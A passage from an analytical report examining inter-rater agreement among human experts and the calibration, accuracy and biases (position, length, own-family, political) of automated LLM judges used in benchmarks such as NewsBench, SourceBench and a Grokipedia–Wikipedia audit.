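| Journalists | 3 | 0.83 |
| Climate scientists | 3 | 0.75 |
| Freelancers from Upwork | 26 | 0.48 |
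| Journalism and media students | 49 | 0.44 |

Individual lay raters disagreed a lot, but their averages were quite stable. The average of 15 lay raters correlated at about 0.87 with the journalists' average and about 0.72 with the scientists'. Using 25 lay raters didn't bring their average any closer to the scientists'. Averaging over more people reduces the effect of random differences between them, but not of a difference between what lay raters and scientists look for.

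The experts' comments help explain the pattern. Journalists most often mentioned the publication's reputation, which lay readers can also judge, while scientists paid more attention to evidence and accuracy. All three journalists gave a BBC News article 5 out of 5, with one citing the BBC's brand, while all three scientists gave it 3. The scientists objected to misleading images and to the word "hothouse" in the headline, which they thought suggested a runaway warming that can't happen on Earth. An evaluator who had hired only the journalists would have recorded perfect agreement and had no reason to check the article again.

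Alpha was also much lower for some subsets of articles. The three journalists who reached 0.83 overall had an alpha of only 0.14 on the 24 articles from politically centrist outlets. They rated nearly all of those articles highly, which lowered alpha because the ratings varied so little.

Disagreements between groups of raters may not change which model ranks first. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In the 2,885 cases where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The experts disagreed with each other on half of all comparisons. Yet the six models finished in the same order whichever group's labels Jha used, because the differences largely cancelled out.

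Jha warns against relying on this. Only one of the gaps between neighbouring models was large, and switching groups of raters had a 28% chance of changing the rank of at least one of the six models. In a ranking of ten evenly spaced models, the chance would be 86%. Differences between raters also don't cancel out for researchers who use labels one at a time, for instance to check an automated judge. The raters judged overall preference, so the figures for neutrality could be quite different.

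### Settling disagreements or recording them

When raters disagree, researchers can either decide on one label or keep all of them. Röttger and colleagues think the choice should depend on what the labels are for. If raters are supposed to apply a particular rule, disagreement means that someone made a mistake or that the rule is unclear, and researchers should fix the problem. When researchers want to find out what people believe, disagreement is part of the result, and measures like alpha don't indicate the quality of the data because raters may differ for good reasons. Approval ratings from opposing political sides serve this second purpose.

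NewsBench takes the first approach. A single label is easy to score, and anyone who has read the rule can argue that the label misapplies it. Deciding on one label also corrects clear errors, such as when an expert overlooks a document that disproves a claim.

Scoring by majority vote makes divided opinion look like certainty. Suppose ten experts judge each of 100 responses from a model, and every response gets six votes for "neutral" and four for "biased". The model scores 100% if the majority decides each response, but 60% if each response counts for the share of experts who judged it neutral.

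Leaving out disputed items isn't a good solution. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five raters agreed on only about a quarter of the items, so a test limited to unanimous cases would lose most of its items. Such a test could also overstate how well models perform. In *Rethinking Ground Truth*, Ruiz (2026) tested how well models that process images and text classify social media posts. The larger models tended to do best where people agreed, but often did worse than medium-sized ones where people disagreed.

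Keeping every label also has problems. Two raters can only agree or split evenly, so their labels show little about how opinion is distributed. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture would take dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, which is affordable with crowdworkers but hardly with former government officials. Raw labels also mix honest differences of opinion with mistakes.

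Researchers can publish the final label together with each rater's original label and reasons. Jha recommends keeping individual labels and reporting who the raters were, and had to leave out one well-known dataset because it contained only combined scores. Goldfarb and colleagues concede that settling on one label can hide meaningful ambiguity, and plan to mark contested cases in future. They could then test whether a model recognises that a case is contested. Since NewsBench's experts already write down their reasons, Forum AI could separate disagreements where someone missed a fact from those where the experts applied different thresholds.

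### Agreement on the wrong answer

High agreement shows that a rule is clear, but the rule may still be a bad one. If the guidelines told raters to call every sentence of more than 20 words biased, careful raters would reach an alpha of 1. Likewise, two NewsBench experts who both flag Al Jazeera as state-controlled may be following guidelines that list it as an example, so their agreement doesn't help settle whether it belongs on the list.

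Experts can also make the same mistakes as one another. *DeepFact* measured how often specialists were wrong, rather than how often they differed, by planting claims with known answers among those they checked. The specialists had PhD-level knowledge and were checking research reports on questions they had proposed in their own fields. They judged only 60.8% of the planted claims correctly. Four-fifths of the planted claims were unsupported, so someone who rejected every one would have scored about 80%.

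The researchers then let the specialists revise the labels. To challenge a label, an AI agent had to submit evidence, and a specialist decided whether it was stronger than the case for the existing label. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the planted claims reached 90.9%. The specialists were much better at weighing two arguments than at checking a claim alone, although some of the improvement must have come from the agents' research.

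This method suits factual claims because researchers can create a false one by altering a true sentence. Except in blatant cases, they can't plant a response known to be biased, because they would first have to decide which rule for neutrality is correct.

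## How well automated judges reproduce human judgements

One run of NewsBench produces about 12,500 responses, far more than its experts could read. The automated judges' scores are useful only if the judges apply the rules as the experts would.

### How a judge is calibrated

Forum AI's procedure for calibrating a judge to match human labels, as described by Wilde and colleagues and Goldfarb and colleagues, has five steps.

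1. Engineers turn the editorial standard into instructions for a model. Naming a source's type may take a single prompt. Checking claims takes several steps, and ordinary code handles anything that needs no judgment, such as adding up scores.
2. The judge labels a calibration set that experts have already labelled, and the engineers look for the rules on which it disagrees with them most.
3. An AI coding agent proposes changes to the instructions for those rules. A person reads the judge's working to see why its verdicts changed.
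4. The engineers repeat this until agreement stops improving or reaches the level found between experts.
5. The finished judge labels a test set that played no part in the earlier steps.

For example, a neutrality judge might at first fail every one-sided essay, even when the user asked for one. Engineers would find the mistake by comparing the judge's verdicts with the experts' labels, and would then instruct the judge to check what the user asked for before grading.

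The final step guards against instructions that work only on the items used to write them.

### Comparing the published results

| Evaluation | What the judge decides | Compared with | Items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench | Whether a state controls the source | Experts' final labels | 147 sources | Weighted F1 0.97 |
| NewsBench | Type of source | Experts' final labels | 146 sources | Weighted F1 0.81 |
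| NewsBench | Whether a response is neutral | Experts' final labels | 159 responses | Weighted F1 0.86 |
| NewsBench | Which way a failed response leans | Experts' final labels | 99 responses | Weighted F1 0.79 |
| NewsBench | Whether a claim is true | Experts' final labels | About 300 claims | Weighted F1 0.75 |
| Wiki Live Challenge | Which of two articles better meets a criterion | Human annotators | 390 verdicts on 10 pairs | 83.6% agreement |
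| SourceBench | Eight ratings of a web page, from 1 to 5 | Average of two graduate students | 45 pages | Average error of 0.37 to 0.91 points, depending on the metric |
| Paired prompts (Anthropic) | Whether two answers are equally helpful | GPT-5 | 250 prompts per model | 92% agreement, kappa 0.55 |
| Paired prompts (Anthropic) | Whether two answers are equally helpful | Claude Opus 4.1 | 250 prompts per model | 94% agreement, kappa 0.76 |

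These results can't be ranked against one another because F1, percentage agreement and average error are different measures, and each depends on how common each label is. Only NewsBench reports results on items that were not used to build or choose the judge.

Anthropic's figures compare its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with other models rather than with people. Because most pairs were even-handed, 92% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.55. Anthropic also reports 85% agreement in a similar evaluation with human graders, and concludes that models are more consistent than people. Models may be more consistent, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

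Jin and colleagues say that SourceBench's judge stayed within half a point of the human ratings on every metric, but their figures show larger errors on three of the eight. The largest error was 0.91 points, for freshness, so the judge could easily rate an outdated page as acceptable. The error in a page's average rating was only 0.20 points, because errors on different metrics partly cancelled out. All these errors were measured on the same 45 pages that were used to choose the examples in the judge's prompts, so the judge's errors on other pages may be larger.

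### What an F1 of 0.86 means for neutrality

NewsBench's neutrality judge matched the experts' final label on 86% of the test responses. Goldfarb and colleagues describe such results as comparable to the agreement between experts, who probably agreed with each other about 87% of the time. But a single expert would match the final label more often than they would match another expert, because when two experts disagree on a pass-or-fail question, the label has to match one of them. If they disagree on 13% of responses, each expert matches the label about 93% of the time on average. This comparison slightly favours the experts, because their own votes help decide the label, but the judge still seems less reliable than one expert.

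Its errors could also distort the published scores. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's responses is truly neutral, and the judge is right about a share $a$ of the neutral responses and $b$ of the others. The share that passes is

$$\text{Pass rate} = pa + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.85, a model whose responses were all neutral would pass only 85% of the time. Gemini's published pass rate of 83.0% would correspond to a true rate of 97%, and Grok's 70.1% to 79%. The actual distortion is probably smaller, because the test set seems to contain a much higher share of failures than ordinary responses do, and perhaps harder cases. Still, the pass rates are better for comparing models than for estimating how many responses are neutral, and even the comparison assumes that the judge is equally accurate for each model.

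### Claims that the judge called false and the experts called true

NewsBench's claim-checking judge agreed with the experts on 74% of the test claims. A judge that called every claim supported would have done slightly better. It would have agreed with them on 80% if a fifth of the claims were unsupported, as Wilde and colleagues state, or on 75% if a quarter were, which fits their precision and recall figures better.

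The published averages imply that, for every 75 true and 25 false claims, the judge correctly flagged about 19 false claims and wrongly flagged about 20 true ones. Its macro F1, which gives false claims the same weight as true ones, was 0.69. That is well above the roughly 0.43 it would get by always answering "true", but just below Forum AI's target of 0.70. Its weighted F1 of 0.75 is above the target.

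Those error rates can't apply to ordinary responses. In the full benchmark, the judge flagged less than 5% of each model's claims, which would be impossible if it wrongly flagged a quarter of all true claims. The test set may contain unusually difficult claims, or Forum AI may have used a different version of the judge for the benchmark. Either way, the test is little help in estimating how many of the benchmark's flags are mistakes.

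Forum AI had senior fact-checkers review more than 200 claims that the judge had flagged as false and the experts had called true. In 60% of these cases, the reviewers thought the flag was correct or reflected a real ambiguity. Wilde and colleagues combined this result with the flags that the experts had agreed with from the start, and estimate that about 85% of all flags were correct or defensible. The test set could have supplied only about 60 disputed flags, so most of the reviewed cases must have come from elsewhere.

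The review suggests that some of the gold labels are wrong, in which case the judge is better than its F1 score indicates. But Wilde and colleagues don't say how many of the 60% were correct and how many were only ambiguous. NewsBench counts ambiguous claims as true, so flagging one is a mistake even if the flag is defensible. The reviewers also checked only the claims that the judge flagged, so they could not find the errors it missed.

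### How uncertain the Wiki Live Challenge figure is

Wang and colleagues compared six possible judges with human annotators on 10 pairs of articles, using 39 criteria for each pair. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the annotators on 83.6% of the 390 verdicts and GPT-5 on 80.7%, so they chose Gemini. If the verdicts were independent, the margin of error for Gemini's figure would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.836 \times 0.164}{390}} \approx 0.037$$

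or 3.7 percentage points. But verdicts on the same pair of articles are unlikely to be independent. The judge rules on all the criteria in a category at once, so a strong overall impression of one article could affect many verdicts. If $m$ is the number of verdicts per pair and $\rho$ the correlation between them, the margin grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 39 verdicts per pair, even a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the margin by 1.7, to about 6.3 points. Gemini's lead over GPT-5 is only 2.9 points, so these figures don't show that Gemini is better. Gemini's score is also probably somewhat too high, since Wang and colleagues chose it because it did best on these same verdicts.

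Wang and colleagues don't report how often the human annotators chose Wikipedia, so we can't tell how well a judge would do by always choosing it. Across the 11 systems in the benchmark, Gemini preferred Wikipedia's article about 71% of the time. If the annotators did too, always choosing Wikipedia would score 71%, and Gemini's 83.6% would be equivalent to a kappa of about 0.60. The weakest of the six judges, at 72.3%, would have done barely better than a judge that always chose Wikipedia. The annotators' rate could be much higher than 71% if the ten pairs included articles from the weaker systems.

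Measured agreement also depends on who the annotators are. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), two graduate students and GPT-4.1 rated how strongly 100 responses endorsed limits on rights. GPT-4.1 gave exactly the same rating as one student on 80% of responses and as the other on 62%, while the students matched each other on only 56%. With just one of these students as annotator, the measured agreement with GPT-4.1 would have been either 80% or 62%, depending on the student.

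### Does expert guidance give a judge better judgment?

Goldfarb and colleagues compared their source-quality judge with two judges that had no expert guidance. They asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to write their own rubrics for rating sources. The agents saw sample prompts, responses and citations, but no expert labels, and had one chance to revise their work. The results, measured against the experts' labels, were:

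| Measure | Expert-guided judge | Codex's rubric | Claude Code's rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking sources (correlation) | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Identifying bad sources (kappa) | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Ranking responses by their sources (correlation) | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Average error in a response's score (out of 100) | 12.8 | 27.6 | 28.9 |

Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that a capable model can't work out the experts' standards by itself. The results support this, but they don't show that the expert-guided judge has better judgment. The study defined a bad source as one that was commercial, informal, state-controlled or writing outside its main area of competence. The expert-guided judge was built around these categories, while the other two judges had to guess them. A law firm's clear summary of a new tax rule might reasonably get a high rating under a rubric, but that rating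 would count as an error if the experts classed the page as commercial.

Comparing how judges rank sources is a slightly fairer test, because the judges don't have to draw the line between good and bad in the same place. Codex did much better here, with a correlation of 0.59, so its rankings seem to reflect many of the experts' preferences even though it wasn't given them.

Giving the unguided judges the written definitions, but no labelled examples, would show how much of the gap comes from knowing the categories. Forum AI could test for better judgment by asking experts who have never seen its standard which source is better in pairs that the judges rank differently. Goldfarb and colleagues plan further tests to separate the effects of different kinds of expert input.

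Even the expert-guided judge was much worse at ranking whole responses than at ranking individual sources. Its average error of 12.8 points is larger than the 7.8-point gap between the best and worst models' source scores in NewsBench. Random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of responses, so the models' average scores may still be sound, but the score of any one response is imprecise.

### The order of the answers

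A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of its position. Researchers test for this by swapping the answers and asking again. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that older open-weight models used as judges picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of cases. Judges choosing at random would do so only half the time, so random choice can't explain the result. The judges were responding to the order, and usually preferred the first answer.

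Newer models vary widely in how much the order of the answers affects their verdicts. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on general benchmarks, using about 541,000 verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge in Wiki Live Challenge, chose the first answer almost exactly half the time (within 0.2 percentage points). The rate for the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away from half, even though it gave almost the same verdicts when asked the same questions again. Repeating a test therefore doesn't reveal this kind of bias.

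The effect of order on a judge can also vary by task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from an even split in Norman and colleagues' test. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected 908 of its verdicts, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second. Verdicts on long texts can be inconsistent too. GPT-5.2 gave contradictory verdicts on 55.6% of pairs in one dataset used in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). Gemini's good result on short answers therefore gives only limited reassurance about its verdicts on whole encyclopedia articles. Wang and colleagues don't mention swapping the order.

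The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and record a tie if its verdict changes. This removes the advantage of position, but Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards any real preference the judge had. The loss may not matter much for rankings. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most inconsistent verdicts concern answers of similar quality, and that these verdicts have little effect on which model ranks higher.

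NewsBench and SourceBench avoid the problem because their judges rate one item at a time.

### Length and appearance

Early automated judges tended to prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this in their 21 judges, with correlations between length and verdict below 0.011. But three of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) still had a length bias. According to that paper, a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such preferences.

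Model judges may also confuse length with wordiness. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges and people rated how verbose answers were. The correlation between ratings and word count was 0.87 for the judges and 0.44 for the people, presumably because people distinguished long answers from padded ones.

An answer's appearance matters more when judging factual reliability. Research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and elaborate formatting sway both automated judges and people. A judge that opens the cited pages, or searches for evidence as NewsBench's judge does, should be harder to fool than one that sees only the answer.

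### Favouring a model's own family

If a Qwen judge often picks Qwen's answers, it may be favouring its own model family, or Qwen may have written the best answers. To separate these explanations, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges rated the same model's answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge, but an average of 54.4% from the other three judges. All four model families received more support from their own family's judge than from the others, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, although no judge was rating its own answers.

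Text from the judge's own model family was more predictable to the judge, which may explain much of the advantage. When Awuni and colleagues accounted for predictability, the family effect shrank by 61%. This suggests that a judge could favour text resembling its own without recognising where it came from, though it doesn't prove that predictability was the cause.

This could affect Anthropic's paired prompts and NewsBench, whose neutrality judge runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and scores Claude Opus 4.7. Subtracting a few points would not correct these scores, because Awuni and colleagues studied older models and general preferences. It is better to use a judge from a company whose models aren't being tested. *Poli-Bias*, the test of how models treat countries in conflicts, does this by using Claude Opus 4.5 to judge only other companies' models.

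### Judges with political leanings

An automated judge of neutrality may have political leanings. Poli-Bias checked for this by hiding the names of the countries from the judge, which changed its scores only slightly. This check was possible because the scenarios were legally identical. It would rarely work for an answer about Obama and Reagan, because the rest of the text would usually identify them.

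Another check is to give judges texts whose slant is already known. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three texts, two that clearly leaned left and right and one that was balanced. Its three judges, from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, clearly distinguished the texts and agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91. But they didn't place the balanced text at the centre of the scale, and averaging their scores would not fix an error they share.

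Comparisons with people are less encouraging. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared how three automated judges and three people rated the political lean of 100 responses on a seven-point scale. The correlation between the two groups' averages was 0.63, so the judges' averages accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the people's. The researchers had chosen responses of a kind on which the judges often disagreed. Such judges could probably detect a large difference between two models, but not reliably label a single response.

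### What an audit without human raters can establish

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, an audit from July 2026, relies entirely on automated judges. Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral rated the articles on 1,394 politicians in both encyclopedias. The scale ran from strongly biased against the politician to strongly biased in favour. These are the shares of articles that each judge considered neutral:

| Judge | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Difference |
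|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.7% | 15.2% | 19.5 points |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 86.7% | 79.2% | 7.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.7% | 84.2% | 5.5 points |
| Grok 4 | 70.0% | 65.6% | 4.4 points |

All four judges rated Wikipedia as more neutral than Grokipedia, including Grok, the model that wrote Grokipedia. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one judge's leanings. Grok may still have favoured its own text, because Awuni and colleagues' method tests for favouritism by comparing a judge with the others, and the other three all gave Wikipedia a larger lead than Grok did.

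The audit can't establish how many articles are biased, because it has no human ratings to show which judge's threshold is right. Across both encyclopedias, DeepSeek rated 13% of the articles as biased and Claude 75%. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles, and their overall agreement (alpha) was 0.40. The judges rarely disagreed about the direction of a bias, so they differed mostly in how strict they were.

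The four judges could also share a bias toward Wikipedia. Removing Wikipedia's definition of neutrality from the prompt changed few ratings, but the models had probably learned that idea of neutrality and Wikipedia's style in training. Earlier studies found that Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's, and a longer article is more likely to contain a slanted sentence. The audit doesn't adjust for length.

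The findings about ideology are somewhat better protected against bias in the judges. The researchers subtracted each judge's rating of a politician's Grokipedia article from its rating of the same politician's Wikipedia article, so a bias against a politician would cancel out if it lowered both ratings equally. The remaining difference was strongest on economics, with Grokipedia more favourable than Wikipedia to politicians from right-wing parties. But the subtraction wouldn't help if the judges detected praise more readily for right-wing politicians than for left-wing ones. Grokipedia might praise both groups more than Wikipedia does, and the judges would then register more of the extra praise for right-wing politicians.

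The researchers acknowledge that nobody has checked the judges' ratings against people's, and suggest doing so on a sample of articles. Raters from both the left and the right could read the same politicians' entries with the encyclopedias' names removed. If they also found Grokipedia more favourable to the economic right, a bias shared by the four models would be a much less likely explanation for that result. Their ratings would also show whether Claude's threshold or DeepSeek's is closer to what people mean by neutral.
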